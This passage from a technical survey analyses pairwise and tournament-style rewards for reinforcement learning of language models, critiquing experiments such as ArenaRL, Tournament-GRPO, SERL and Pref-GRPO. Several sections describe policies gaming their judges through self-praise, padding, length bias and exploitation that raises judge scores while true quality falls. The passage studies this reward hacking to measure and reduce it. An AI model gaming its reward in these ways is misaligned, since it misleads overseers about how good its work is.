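| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5 | 69.9 | 23.2 |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9 | 66.3 | 24.5 |

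The seeded bracket came within 0.4 points of the round robin using half as many comparisons. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it offers the best balance between computation and accuracy, and they use it in their other experiments.

The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the averages, because the seeded bracket's entire lead over the schedules with fewer comparisons comes from Search. On the other four subtasks combined, it scored lowest of the five schedules, although all five were within 1.4 points of each other. With 50 requests and one verdict on each, the standard error of a Search score would be about 6 points. Sampling error of that size is too small to explain the 17.5-point gap between the seeded bracket and double elimination, but a difference between training runs could contribute to it, and the table gives only one result per schedule.

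The comparison also can't show how much the seeding helped. Double elimination started from a random draw, so it differs from the seeded bracket in both the draw and the format. A single-elimination bracket with a random draw would have isolated the effect of seeding, but the table does not include one.

Evidence on the Swiss system is mixed too. In ArenaRL, a Swiss tournament that ranked answers by wins, then by their opponents' total wins, trained a weaker model than a round robin did. In *WATERFALL* (2026), which uses tournaments to choose among reward functions instead of answers, a Swiss schedule found the same top three as a round robin for $8.48 instead of $15.40. However, group-relative training needs a full ranking, which is harder to produce than a top three.

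### Why the headline result is higher

ArenaRL's main result on Open-Travel is 41.8, using groups of 16 answers. The model scored 32.5 with groups of 8 and 20.8 with groups of two, which allow only one comparison. Going from 8 to 16 raised the score on one-day trip planning from 34.9 to 58.0. Zhang and colleagues argue that a larger group is more likely to contain an excellent answer for the policy to learn from.

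The larger group also takes more compute, because the policy writes twice as many answers per prompt and the judge makes slightly more than twice as many comparisons. The report of the main experiment includes no round robin with groups of 16, so the evidence that a bracket nearly matches a round robin comes only from groups of eight, where the bracket halves the number of comparisons. The claim remains untested for groups of 16, where the bracket would cut comparisons by three quarters.

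The baselines in the main experiment used pointwise scores with either GRPO or the related algorithm GSPO. Open-DeepResearch, a second benchmark, has 100 research tasks, and its win rates count only the tasks on which the model produced a valid report. The last column averages scores from three writing benchmarks.

| | Open-Travel | Open-DeepResearch, win rate | Open-DeepResearch, valid reports | Writing |
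|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 16.4 | 16.7 | 32% | 72.2 |
| GRPO, pointwise scores | 16.4 | 25.2 | 17% | 73.6 |
| GSPO, pointwise scores | 17.2 | 25.2 | 21% | 73.0 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8 | 64.3 | 99% | 80.3 |

ArenaRL did much better on every task, and on the research tasks the model also learned to finish its reports. The other models often ran out of context before writing a report, so GRPO's win rate of 25.2% is based on only 17 reports.

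Besides using a bracket, ArenaRL gave its judge the reasoning and tool calls along with the final answer, while the baselines' judge was given only the final answer. The test on the two agent benchmarks also scored the reasoning, so ArenaRL trained on more of what the test measured. A pointwise baseline that also judged the reasoning would show how much of the gain comes from comparing answers. On the writing tasks, which involve no tools, ArenaRL's lead over GRPO was smaller, at 6.7 points.

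Qwen3-Max was the judge in training and one of the two judges in the agent tests, alongside Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues compared the automatic verdicts with human ones and found agreement in 73.9% of cases, so the gains are unlikely to come only from fitting one judge's preferences.

### Repeating random brackets

*Tournament-GRPO* deals with the draw differently. Instead of seeding one bracket, it runs several with random draws and adds up the results. For each prompt, the policy writes eight research reports, and the method works as follows:

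1. It shuffles the reports and divides them into pools of G.
2. The judge picks a fixed number of winners from each pool, using a list of criteria written for that prompt. Each winner gets one point and advances.
3. The method shuffles the winners and repeats the process until only one or two remain, depending on the version.
4. It runs the whole tournament M times, adds up the points and applies min–max scaling.

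With pools of two and one winner from each, a tournament is an ordinary bracket and takes seven judge calls. The other version uses pools of four, keeps two winners from each and stops when two reports remain. It takes three calls per tournament, but the judge reads four reports in each call. In both versions, half of the reports score no points in any one tournament.

Repeating the draw removes much of the luck. In the example with a, b, c and d, averaging over the three possible draws gives a, b and c one win each and d none. After normalisation, these averages give the same advantages as a round robin. But a few repeats don't guarantee this result. After three random brackets, a, b and c have equal points only if each draw came up once, which happens 22% of the time.

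Even with unlimited repeats, bracket points are not the same as win rates. If the judge always follows a clear order, a large number of random brackets would lead to these advantages for eight answers:

| True rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wins per bracket | 3.00 | 1.43 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Advantage from repeated brackets | +2.32 | +0.61 | +0.14 | −0.21 | −0.46 | −0.64 | −0.80 | −0.96 |
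| Advantage from a round robin | +1.53 | +1.09 | +0.65 | +0.22 | −0.22 | −0.65 | −1.09 | −1.53 |

The order is right, but the best answer gets far more of the credit, and the fourth-best gets a negative advantage instead of a positive one. This is because a strong answer can collect points in every round, while most others drop out after one or two matches. Repeated brackets therefore push the policy more strongly towards the best answer in each group and distinguish less between the weak ones. Counting points also ignores the strength of an answer's opponents, which fitted ratings such as those of Zhou and colleagues take into account.

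Repeats don't correct a judge's consistent biases either, because every bracket uses the same judge, but they do reveal when its verdicts conflict. *Tournament-GRPO* describes one training group that played two brackets with pools of two. A champion gets three points, and the highest total over both brackets was also three, so two different reports must have won one bracket each and lost their first match in the other. If the reports had a clear order and the judge were consistent, the same report would have won both.

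### What the repeats cost and what they gained

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a 72-billion-parameter judge from the same family and tested it on Deep Research Bench. The tournaments in this table used pools of two:

| Reward | Judge calls per group | Training time | Score after the first epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, average of five methods | 8 | 11.5 h | 38.98 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 h | 46.25 |
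| Tournament, M = 1 | 7 | 59.7 h | 42.40 |
| Tournament, M = 2 | 14 | 62.9 h | 51.01 |
| Tournament, M = 3 | 21 | 67.8 h | 52.28 |
| Tournament, M = 4 | 28 | 73.1 h | 46.33 |

With three brackets (M = 3), the tournament used a quarter fewer calls than comparing all pairs, took 23.5% less time and scored 6 points higher. For a group of eight, brackets save calls only when M is below 4. Running time depends only partly on the number of calls. Four brackets took 15 hours less than all pairs with the same number of calls, and a single bracket took five times as long as pointwise scoring with about the same number.

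The scores don't rise steadily with M, and the best setting changes from one epoch to the next:

| | Pools of two, first epoch | Pools of two, second epoch | Pools of four, first epoch | Pools of four, second epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = 1 | 42.40 | 50.20 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| M = 2 | 51.01 | 52.96 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| M = 3 | 52.28 | 47.81 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| M = 4 | 46.33 | 55.04 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
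| M = 8 | 46.98 | 53.84 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

The paper's headline gain of 4.52 points is the difference between 55.09 and the 50.57 that comparing all pairs scored after the second epoch. But the strongest baseline at that point was GDPO, a pointwise method that normalises each part of the reward separately. It scored 50.71, up from 40.61 after the first epoch.

*Tournament-GRPO* attributes the pattern to the stage of training. Early on, reports differ widely in quality, and pools of two quickly eliminate the weak ones. Later, the reports are closer in quality, and keeping two winners from a pool of four gives a gentler signal. This is plausible but does not explain why M = 3 does worse than M = 2 and M = 4 in both versions after the second epoch.

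Chance is a simpler explanation, because every score comes from a single training run. The ten tournament settings average 47.1 after the first epoch and 51.8 after the second, only about 1 point above all pairs each time. The gains of 6 and 4.5 points are for the best of the ten settings, chosen on the same benchmark used to measure the gain. Repeating the runs for a few settings would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

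Results from longer training give some support for using more repeats. After the third epoch, pools of two scored 51.91 with M = 1, 54.46 with M = 4 and 55.34 with M = 8. But M = 8 needs 56 calls per group, twice as many as comparing all pairs.

The researchers also had a different judge, Qwen3-30B, evaluate models from the end of the first epoch. Four tournament models scored between 38.6 and 43.1, and the model trained on all pairs scored 35.5. The original judge had ranked one of those four below the all-pairs model, so the ranking depends partly on which judge is used. The standard deviations were 0.1 or less, but they come from evaluating the same models three times and don't measure how much a second training run would differ.

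On HealthBench-Professional, a test of medical answers, the all-pairs model scored 51.69. Models trained with pools of two scored 52.54 with two repeats (M = 2) and between 51.05 and 51.56 with one, three or four. All of these models beat the best pointwise method, which scored 50.55, and every tournament model scored less than a point away from the all-pairs model.

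## What changes when answers face fixed opponents?

Round robins and brackets compare the answers in a group with one another. A developer can instead compare every answer with the same opponent, which takes about one comparison per answer. In the table below, w_iz is the verdict on answer i against opponent z.

| Opponent | Reward for answer i | Comparisons, K = 8 | What the reward measures |
|---|---|---|---|
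| One random groupmate g (a pivot) | w_ig | 7 | Whether i beats one sample from the current policy |
| The policy's greedy answer | Rank of the score that i gets beside it | 7 | How i compares with the policy's most likely answer |
| One stored answer z | w_iz | 8 | Whether i beats z |
| M stored answers | (1/M) × Σ w_iz | 8M | The share of a fixed set that i beats |
| An answer from a changing pool of models | w_iz | 8 | Whether i beats a model near the policy's level |
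| Every groupmate | (1/(K − 1)) × Σ w_ij | 28 | The share of the group that i beats |

Comparing each answer in a group of K with M stored answers takes K × M comparisons, which is fewer than a round robin only when M is below (K − 1)/2. The maximum is therefore three stored answers for a group of 8 and seven for a group of 16.

### An opponent from the same group

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a creative writing model by comparing its answers with a random pivot. An answer that beats the pivot gets +1, and any other answer gets −1. The method uses these rewards directly as advantages, without subtracting a mean or dividing by a standard deviation.

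If there are no ties, an answer's expected advantage is 2p(y) − 1, where p(y) is again its chance of beating a sample from the current policy. On average, a pivot therefore moves the policy in the same direction as round-robin win rates. The average reward still can't show whether the policy is improving, and cyclic preferences can still make the policy cycle. The reward is also noisier because it uses one comparison instead of K − 1.

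Comparing every answer with the same opponent, called the pivot, removes some of the luck. If each answer is compared with a different random opponent, a weaker answer can win while a stronger one loses because it drew a harder opponent. With a shared pivot and a judge that follows a clear order, a weaker answer can tie with a stronger one but never score higher.

A very strong or very weak pivot is a problem because it gives nearly all answers the same reward. If the pivot is the best answer in the group, every answer gets −1, including the second best. *Writing-Zero* discards such lopsided groups, which for 16 answers means those where at least 13 have the same reward. This most often removes the groups that the judge ranks most consistently. If the judge followed a clear order, the rule would discard the group for 7 of the 16 possible pivots, but if the judge picked winners at random,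 the rule would discard only about 2% of groups.

On the team's own writing test, a pretrained 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 1.23 to 3.84 with this method and to 2.83 with GRPO and a pointwise reward model. The model trained on pointwise scores learned to praise its own work, and its self-explanations were seven times as long. A second pair of models, trained from a fine-tuned version, scored closer together, at 3.93 and 3.69. Human raters preferred the pivot-trained model on 28 of 166 prompts and the other on 18, a gap that could easily be chance. Both comparisons changed the judge as well as the advantage rule, so they don't isolate the effect of the pivot.

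ArenaRL's greedy anchor also changes with the policy. The judge scores each answer against the anchor, and Zhang and colleagues base rewards on the ranking of those scores, so two answers that both beat the anchor can still receive different rewards. Training with these comparisons alone produced a weaker model than training with a round robin, as the previous section described.

### Why a stored opponent gives an ordinary reward

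The reward changes character when the opponent stays the same throughout training. Let r(y) be the probability that answer y beats an answer from a fixed source, such as a stored set or a frozen model. This number depends on the prompt and on y but not on the rest of the group. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that a policy's win rate against a reference policy is the average of such a function:

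win rate of π = Σ π(y) × r(y).

A win rate against fixed opponents is an ordinary expected reward, so the usual argument for baselines applies. One answer's wins don't reduce the rewards of other answers in its group, and both RLOO and GRPO without division by the standard deviation follow the true gradient. Unlike a round-robin win rate, this reward also keeps its intended weight when combined with other rewards.

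Fixed opponents also make progress visible. In the earlier example with one good and one bad answer, the policy went from giving the good answer 30% of the time to 90%, but its round-robin win rate stayed at 0.5. Against stored samples from the original policy, its win rate would have risen from 0.5 to 0.8.

These rewards can't contain a cycle, because each answer's reward is a single number that stays the same as the policy changes. But if the judge's preferences are cyclic, the choice of anchor determines which answer gets the highest reward. Suppose that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. With a as the anchor, c gets 1, a copy of a gets 1/2 and b gets 0, so training settles on c. With b as the anchor it settles on a, and with c as the anchor it settles on b. Using all three as anchors gives each answer an average of 1/2.

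Xu and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they ranked 20 language models by win rate against a single baseline model. The order changed with the baseline. A full round robin with a Bradley–Terry fit raised the rank correlation with human votes only from 95.0% to 96.4%. A fixed set of opponents can also keep favouring an answer that loses to another one, and using an opponent that changes can sometimes correct this error.

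### How the signal saturates

An anchor divides a group into winners and losers but doesn't rank the answers within each part. If eight answers have a clear order, with four above the anchor and four below, GRPO gives the best and the fourth-best the same advantage, +1. A round robin would give them +1.53 and +0.22.

The anchor provides less information as the policy improves. Suppose that each answer in a group of eight independently beats the anchor with the same probability:

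| Chance of beating the anchor | Groups with eight identical rewards | Pairs of answers with different rewards | Standard deviation of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 17% | 32% | 0.40 |
| 90% | 43% | 18% | 0.30 |
| 95% | 66% | 10% | 0.22 |
| 99% | 92% | 2% | 0.10 |

When answers beat the anchor 95% of the time, two thirds of the groups have no effect on training. Most of the others have seven wins and one loss, which GRPO turns into advantages of +0.38 and −2.65. Training then mostly discourages occasional failures and doesn't reward an excellent answer more than a good one. An anchor that is too strong loses as much information, since a 5% chance of winning gives the same figures with the signs of the advantages reversed.

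The last column also indicates how fast the policy can improve. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a 501-billion-parameter open-weight model, argues that under GRPO the mean reward rises in proportion to the standard deviation within groups. The researchers fitted one constant on a single run, then predicted the gains of different reward components across 318 runs. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. By this rule, a policy that beats its anchor 95% of the time improves less than half as fast as one that beats it 50% of the time.

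An average win rate can hide saturation. If the policy beats the anchor 99% of the time on half the prompts and 61% on the rest, the average is 80%, but 47% of groups have no effect, compared with 17% if the win rate were 80% on every prompt. Developers therefore need to check the win rate for each prompt.

In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in evaluation by comparing 22 models on 750 prompts and trying each model as the anchor. The strongest, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others ranked. Comparisons against o3 separated two models in 45% of cases, while comparisons against o3 Mini did so in 61%. (With plain wins and losses the limit is about 50%, but this judge also distinguished slight from clear wins.) The ranking based on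 o3 correlated at 0.82 with the ranking from all pairs, while the ranking based on a mid-level anchor, Gemma 3 27B, correlated at 0.96.

Training gives a similar but less regular picture. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-RL*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on long-form writing, with a reward of 1 for beating a reference answer, 1/2 for a tie and 0 for a loss. They tried references from different sources:

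| Source of the reference | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 |
| The model's own earlier answers | 86.80 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| The best available answer to each prompt | 82.51 |

In this experiment, a reference that was too strong did far more harm than one that was too weak. The strongest references left the model worse than it was before training, because it rarely won early on. The model's own answers were the easiest references to beat. The researchers report that the reward saturated quickly with them, but the final score was almost the same as with Qwen-Plus. QUEST's teacher reports were also unsuitable as references because they nearly always beat the policy.

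### Spreading out the references

In *Tournament Style RL* (2026), the researchers collect and rank a small set of reference answers of varying quality before training. During training, a judge compares each new answer with every reference, and the answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, which is a Borda score against a fixed set. The reward doesn't depend on the ranking, so beating the best reference counts as much as beating the worst.

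Suppose four references sit at the 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles of the policy's answers, and the judge makes no mistakes. The reward then has five levels and gives different values to 80% of pairs of answers, compared with 50% for a single anchor in the middle. One wrong verdict would change the reward by 1/4 instead of 1. But eight answers need 32 comparisons, four more than in a round robin, and the set still saturates eventually. Once 80% of answers beat all four references, with the rest spread evenly over the lower levels, the reward separates only 35% of pairs.

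*Tournament Style RL* reports clearly better results than existing methods across four subjective tasks and two models, and human raters also preferred the method's outputs in blind comparisons. The method is stable because it keeps the references fixed, so an answer's reward no longer varies with the opponents the policy happened to sample. The remaining variation comes from the judge's inconsistency, which averaging over several references reduces.

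### Replacing opponents as the policy improves

Another way to delay saturation is to change the opponent during training. Lei and colleagues store five answers to each prompt, one from the initial policy and four from stronger models, and sort them by quality. The policy starts against the weakest. When it wins, its next answer to that prompt is compared with the next stronger reference. Each prompt advances separately, so the policy can face a strong opponent on an easy prompt and a weak one on a hard prompt. The policy advances after a single win and never moves back down, so a mistaken verdict can raise the difficulty too early.

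Training with this schedule gave an average score of 84.49 on three writing benchmarks, compared with 83.41 without a schedule and 82.17 before reinforcement learning. The standard deviations were 0.1 to 0.4 points, but they come from repeated evaluations, not repeated training. Preparing the data used about $609 of model calls and 76 GPU hours. The judge then cost about $54 per training run.

*Elo-Evolve* chooses opponents by rating. Its policy, Qwen2.5-7B, starts with an Elo rating of 1350, and its pool contains Qwen2.5-14B at 1400, Qwen2.5-32B at 1700 and Qwen3-8B at 2000. One step works as follows:

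1. For each prompt, the method draws an opponent with a probability proportional to exp(−|rating difference|/T), where T is a temperature.
2. The judge compares every answer in the group with that opponent's stored answer. A win earns 1 and anything else 0.
3. If an answer is more than 300 words longer than the opponent's, its reward is 0.
4. GRPO updates the policy, and the results update the policy's Elo rating.

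With T = 200, the policy at first faces the 14-billion-parameter model 79% of the time, the 32-billion-parameter model 17% and Qwen3-8B 4%. As its rating rises, it faces stronger opponents more often. With T = 20 it nearly always faces the opponent closest in rating, and with T = 2000 the choice is almost random.

All the answers in a group face the same stored opponent, so they don't affect each other's rewards. The opponents get harder over time, so the win rate may stay flat even when the model is improving, and progress has to be measured by Elo rating instead.

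The next table gives results after 500 steps.

| Training | AlpacaEval, plain win rate | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4 | 33.6 | 7.84 |
| Pointwise reward model | 49.0 | 37.4 | 7.79 |
| Against Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.6 | 35.7 | 7.76 |
| Against Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2 | 35.8 | 7.99 |
| Against Qwen2.5-32B | 51.2 | 35.6 | 7.89 |
| Against Qwen3-8B | 46.5 | 34.3 | 7.86 |
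| Changing opponents, T = 200 | 51.2 | 38.0 | 7.82 |

Only the plain win rates fit the idea that an opponent can be too weak or too strong. On length-corrected win rate, the runs against the four fixed opponents end within 1.6 points of each other, and the run against the weakest opponent had the best score of any method at steps 100 and 300. The changing pool only matched the best fixed opponent on plain win rate and beat the pointwise model by 0.6 points on length-corrected win rate, which is weak evidence for choosing opponents by rating.

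In the temperature test, the policy trained with T = 20 reached the highest Elo rating of the three settings, 2400. But its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 50.8 to 43.6 after several hundred steps of training against only Qwen3-8B. The policy probably learned to beat that model's particular answers in ways that didn't help elsewhere. *Elo-Evolve* attributes the drop to a decline in Qwen3-8B itself, but this can't be the cause, because the method computed and stored all the opponents' answers before training. The scores the paper cites as evidence of the decline belong to a policy trained against Qwen3-8B.

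### Fixed anchors in the Beam model

Reflection AI used fixed anchors to make Beam more helpful in open-ended conversation. Each prompt had one stored anchor answer, written by another model and checked for factual accuracy and outdated claims. A judge compared each of Beam's answers with the anchor on nine qualities, such as correctness, focus and tone, and gave one of five verdicts from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured. The training system mapped the verdicts to rewards from 0 to 1. Having five verdicts delays saturation, because a narrow win and a clear win get different rewards.

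The researchers also avoided judging each pair twice. For any one prompt, they put Beam's answers always first or always second. If the position adds the same amount b to every reward in the group, subtracting the group's mean removes b. This doesn't work when answers in the same group are compared with each other, because one of the two has to come first. Even with a fixed opponent, position bias can still push the win rate towards an extreme, so that fewer pairs of answers in the group get different results. A bias that raises the chance of winning from 50% to 80% cuts the share of such pairs from one half to about a third.

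Pairwise verdicts worked better than the two alternatives that Reflection AI tried. Pointwise scores within each group covered only about a quarter of the reward range. Preference logits, which express the judge's confidence in its choice, gave nearly the maximum reward even when answers differed little or not at all. Soft verdicts such as these can therefore fail when the judge is overconfident.

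Anchors that were too easy had saturated before training began, and those from mid-sized models had saturated by the end. In the first version of the recipe, Beam's score on a separate test rose early, then collapsed as the policy learned to exploit the judge. The second version used stronger judges and anchors, which prevented the collapse, but it soon stopped improving.

The final version added a length penalty to offset the judge's preference for long answers. It also added two more graders, which reduced the reward for padding, such as needless follow-up questions and self-praise, and for withholding content, such as asking for clarification instead of answering. With these changes, the test score rose throughout training. Reflection AI changed several parts of the recipe at once, so we can't tell from these runs how much the stronger anchors contributed.

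A rising win rate against the training anchors could not distinguish these outcomes, because a policy can raise it by exploiting the judge. The researchers therefore measured progress with a separate judge, 455 prompts and six other anchor models ranging from weak to strong. They also collected new human ratings every two weeks to recalibrate that judge. It predicted that the finished Beam model would beat GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3%.

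## Do comparison rewards train better models, and can they be exploited?

Most experiments that favour comparison rewards also changed something else, often by using a different judge, more judge calls or a different training algorithm. ArenaRL's large gains, for example, came with a judge that received the agent's reasoning as well as its final answer. To test whether comparing answers itself helps, an experiment has to keep the judge fixed and change only how its output becomes a reward.

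### The same scores, turned into win rates

*Pref-GRPO* compared pointwise and pairwise rewards by training FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, on 5,000 prompts with groups of eight images. In one version the rewards were scores from UnifiedReward, a pointwise model. In the main version they were win rates from a different model, UnifiedReward-Think, which compared the images in pairs.

When training used pointwise scores from UnifiedReward, the scores kept rising while the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. With HPSv2, another pointwise model, the images became oversaturated and their quality collapsed at around step 160. The main version of *Pref-GRPO* showed neither problem.

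The control run was trained on win rates computed from UnifiedReward's scores, counting a win whenever one image scored higher than another. UniGenBench, the paper's own benchmark, has 600 prompts and checks each image against one to five specific requirements. GenEval tests whether the right objects appear with the right colours and positions. The last two columns are automatic image-quality scores that none of these runs used as a reward.

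| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 6.31 |
| Win rates computed from those scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 6.52 |

Switching from scores to win rates accounts for 0.70 of the full method's 5.84-point gain on UniGenBench (12%), and for 19% to 26% of its gains on the other three measures. The rest came with the new judge, but part of that may still be due to comparison, since a judge that sees two images together can notice differences it would miss when scoring them separately. A training run in which UnifiedReward-Think scored each image alone would have shown whether this was the case.

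Even the 0.70-point difference is uncertain, because the paper gives one result per method and reports the untrained model's UniGenBench score as 61.30 in one comparison and 60.97 in another.

The control had a clearer effect on the drift towards dark images, which it substantially reduced, though the evidence is a set of sample images rather than a measurement of brightness. The images support the conclusion in *Pref-GRPO* that relative comparison is the key stabilising factor, but the benchmark scores suggest that the choice of judge mattered more for quality.

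### Why win rates could slow exploitation

*Pref-GRPO* attributes the drift to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which turns tiny score gaps into large advantages. This can't fully explain the control, because win rates magnify small gaps too.

A more likely reason is that win rates limit how much one unusual image can gain. Suppose that seven images score 3.10, 3.11 and so on up to 3.16, and that the eighth scores 3.40. Four of the eight get these advantages:

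| Score | 3.40 | 3.16 | 3.14 | 3.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage from scores | +2.59 | −0.04 | −0.26 | −0.70 |
| Advantage from win rates | +1.53 | +1.09 | +0.22 | −1.53 |

With scores, training reinforces only the top image. If that image scored highest because the scorer overrates its dark style, the policy moves straight towards that style. With win rates, the top image's advantage is about 40% smaller, and three other images also get positive advantages. This also slows learning if the top image really is outstanding.

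If every image in a group is equally dark and the scorer adds the same bonus to each, subtracting the group mean removes that bonus from pointwise scores too. The difference here therefore does not come from comparison rewards being relative.

Pointwise scores can reach a maximum for every answer in a group, at which point the advantages are zero and the policy stops changing. Win rates don't level off in this way, because some answers still beat others however far training has gone. If a judge slightly prefers longer answers, the longest answer in a group has an edge whether the average length is 500 words or 5,000.

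### A bias that holds in every comparison

Random mistakes by a judge do little harm. *Pref-GRPO* tested this by reversing each verdict with a probability of 10%. An image with a true win rate of w then has an expected win rate of

0.9 × w + 0.1 × (1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.8 × w,

so the expected order stays the same and only the gaps shrink. The UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92, which is still well above the pointwise versions.

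A consistent bias is different. Suppose that answer i has quality q_i and length ℓ_i, and that the judge follows a Bradley–Terry model with an added taste for length of strength b:

probability that i beats j = σ(q_i − q_j + b × (ℓ_i − ℓ_j)).

This equals σ(s_i − s_j) with s_i = q_i + b × ℓ_i. An unbiased judge would give the same verdicts on answers whose true qualities were s_i. Win rates, Copeland scores, brackets and fitted strengths are all computed from the verdicts, so none of them can separate the bias from real quality. Comparing more pairs only makes the estimate of s_i more precise.

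Ou and colleagues saw this happen in SERL, where a model judges its own answers. When they trained it to write summaries without controlling length, the average length passed 1,000 tokens within a few iterations. With their length control, it stayed around 600.

The length control uses the answers' lengths, which the verdicts don't contain. A comparison counts only if the winner's length is within 20% of the loser's, and each win is worth the loser's length divided by the winner's. An answer of 550 tokens that beats one of 500 earns 0.91 of a win, while one of 450 tokens would earn 1.11. An answer 30% longer than all of its groupmates earns nothing, even if the judge prefers it every time. An excellent answer 30% shorter than the others also earns nothing, and the rule doesn't correct biases unrelated to length.

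### A model that judges itself

SERL trains Qwen3-8B to both write answers and judge them. For each prompt, the model writes four answers and compares every pair. Each answer's reward is its length-adjusted win rate. The model also earns a reward of +1 for each verdict if the winner it chose ranks above the loser in the overall ranking, −1 if it ranks below, and 0 if they tie.

The second reward encourages consistency, not necessarily accuracy. If the model always preferred the more flattering answer, its verdicts would agree with its own ranking, so training would not correct them.

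SERL raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 52.37% to 59.90%. The table compares SERL with other methods that train the same model on its own judgments, and with versions of SERL that lack one component.

| Method | Length-corrected win rate | Plain win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 52.37 | 55.07 |
| Self-Rewarding, pointwise scores | 51.29 | 53.69 |
| Online DPO, pairwise verdicts | 54.07 | 59.74 |
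| SERL without the reward for verdicts | 54.50 | 65.47 |
| SERL without swapping the order | 54.01 | 63.33 |
| SERL | 59.90 | 69.88 |

SERL scored 8.6 points higher than Self-Rewarding on the length-corrected measure, but the two differ in more than the type of judgment. Self-Rewarding trains in separate rounds with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), whereas SERL updates the model continuously with a version of GRPO. Ou and colleagues also removed the supervised training that Self-Rewarding normally starts with, so that no method had outside data, but this may have weakened the baseline. They did not train with GRPO on the model's own pointwise scores, which would have tested the effect of the judgment type directly.

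With win rates as SERL's only reward, the length-corrected win rate rose by 2.1 points, and adding the reward for verdicts brought the gain to 7.5. Most of the improvement on this measure therefore depended on training the judge as well. Swapping the order of the answers mattered about as much. Without it, the model came to prefer whichever answer it saw second.

Other tests gave smaller differences between methods. GPT-4o preferred SERL's summaries to those of Online DPO in 55.2% of comparisons and its stories in 50.5%. Against the untrained model, SERL won 62.8% of comparisons on summaries and 61.5% on stories. Its stories were about 21% longer than the untrained model's, so some of that preference may be for length.

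### One judge, asked in four ways

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, come closer to isolating the comparison for text. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,000 prompts from real conversations, with groups of eight answers and the untrained Qwen3-1.7B as the judge. The judge always gave scores, but the number of answers it saw at once varied:

- In the pointwise version, it scored each answer alone.
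- In the pivot version, it scored each answer beside one randomly chosen groupmate.
- In the exhaustive version, it scored every pair in both orders.
- In the triplet version, it scored answers in sets of three.

Each answer's reward was its average score, so a large margin counted for more than a small one, unlike in a win rate. The experiment tests whether seeing answers side by side improves a judge's scores, not whether counting wins is better than scoring.

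Arena-Hard 2.0 has separate sections for difficult prompts and creative writing. The last row shows training with Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that scores each answer on its own, without written reasoning.

| Reward | Judge calls per group | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2.0, plain | Arena-Hard, difficult prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
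| Before training | – | 37.5 | 39.2 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Pointwise | 8 | 40.1 | 46.2 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Pivot | 14 | 41.0 | 42.8 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| Every pair | 56 | 43.9 | 49.2 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| Triplets | 56 | 42.0 | 48.1 | 10.1 | 13.1 |
| Skywork, pointwise | 8 | 43.0 | 47.2 | 6.0 | 8.4 |

Scoring every pair beat pointwise scoring on all four measures. The gap is clearest on difficult prompts, where the reported margins of error are about 0.8 points. On creative writing, the margins are about 1.5 points and the two methods' ranges overlap. The pivot version, which compares each response with a single shared opponent, gave little of the benefit. It beat pointwise scoring on three measures but did worse on plain AlpacaEval.

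But the exhaustive version used 56 judge calls, seven times as many as the pointwise one, and averaging more scores makes any reward less noisy. Aggarwal and colleagues did not include a pointwise version that graded each answer seven times, which would have used the same number of calls. They fairly describe the experiment as a test of using more computation for judging.

Performance depends heavily on the judge. Skywork, a trained reward model that scores each response separately, came within a point of the exhaustive pairwise version on length-controlled AlpacaEval. Athene, another pointwise reward model, had the highest creative-writing score, 15.8, but scored 4.3 on difficult prompts.

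In the same paper's mathematics experiments, every judge was pointwise and the policy was again Qwen3-1.7B. The policy averaged 35.2 on five competitions before training. After training, it averaged 38.8 with its own starting model as judge, 41.9 with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 as judge, and 43.4 when that larger judge had first been trained on the policy's own answers. When the larger judge was instead trained on other models' answers, the results were 40.4 and 41.1, both lower than with no extra training, even though the judge had become more accurate on those models' answers. A judge's accuracy on fixed data can therefore be a poor guide to how well it trains a policy.

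### Policies that learn to please the judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested directly whether policies exploit their judges. It used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. Smaller judges were trained on that model's judgments, and policies were trained against the smaller judges. The policies were then evaluated with gpt-oss-120b to check whether they had improved by its standard too.

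When pointwise judges gave a score without reasoning first, most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed this decline but did not prevent it. Neither a penalty for moving away from the starting model nor a written list of criteria for each prompt stopped it.

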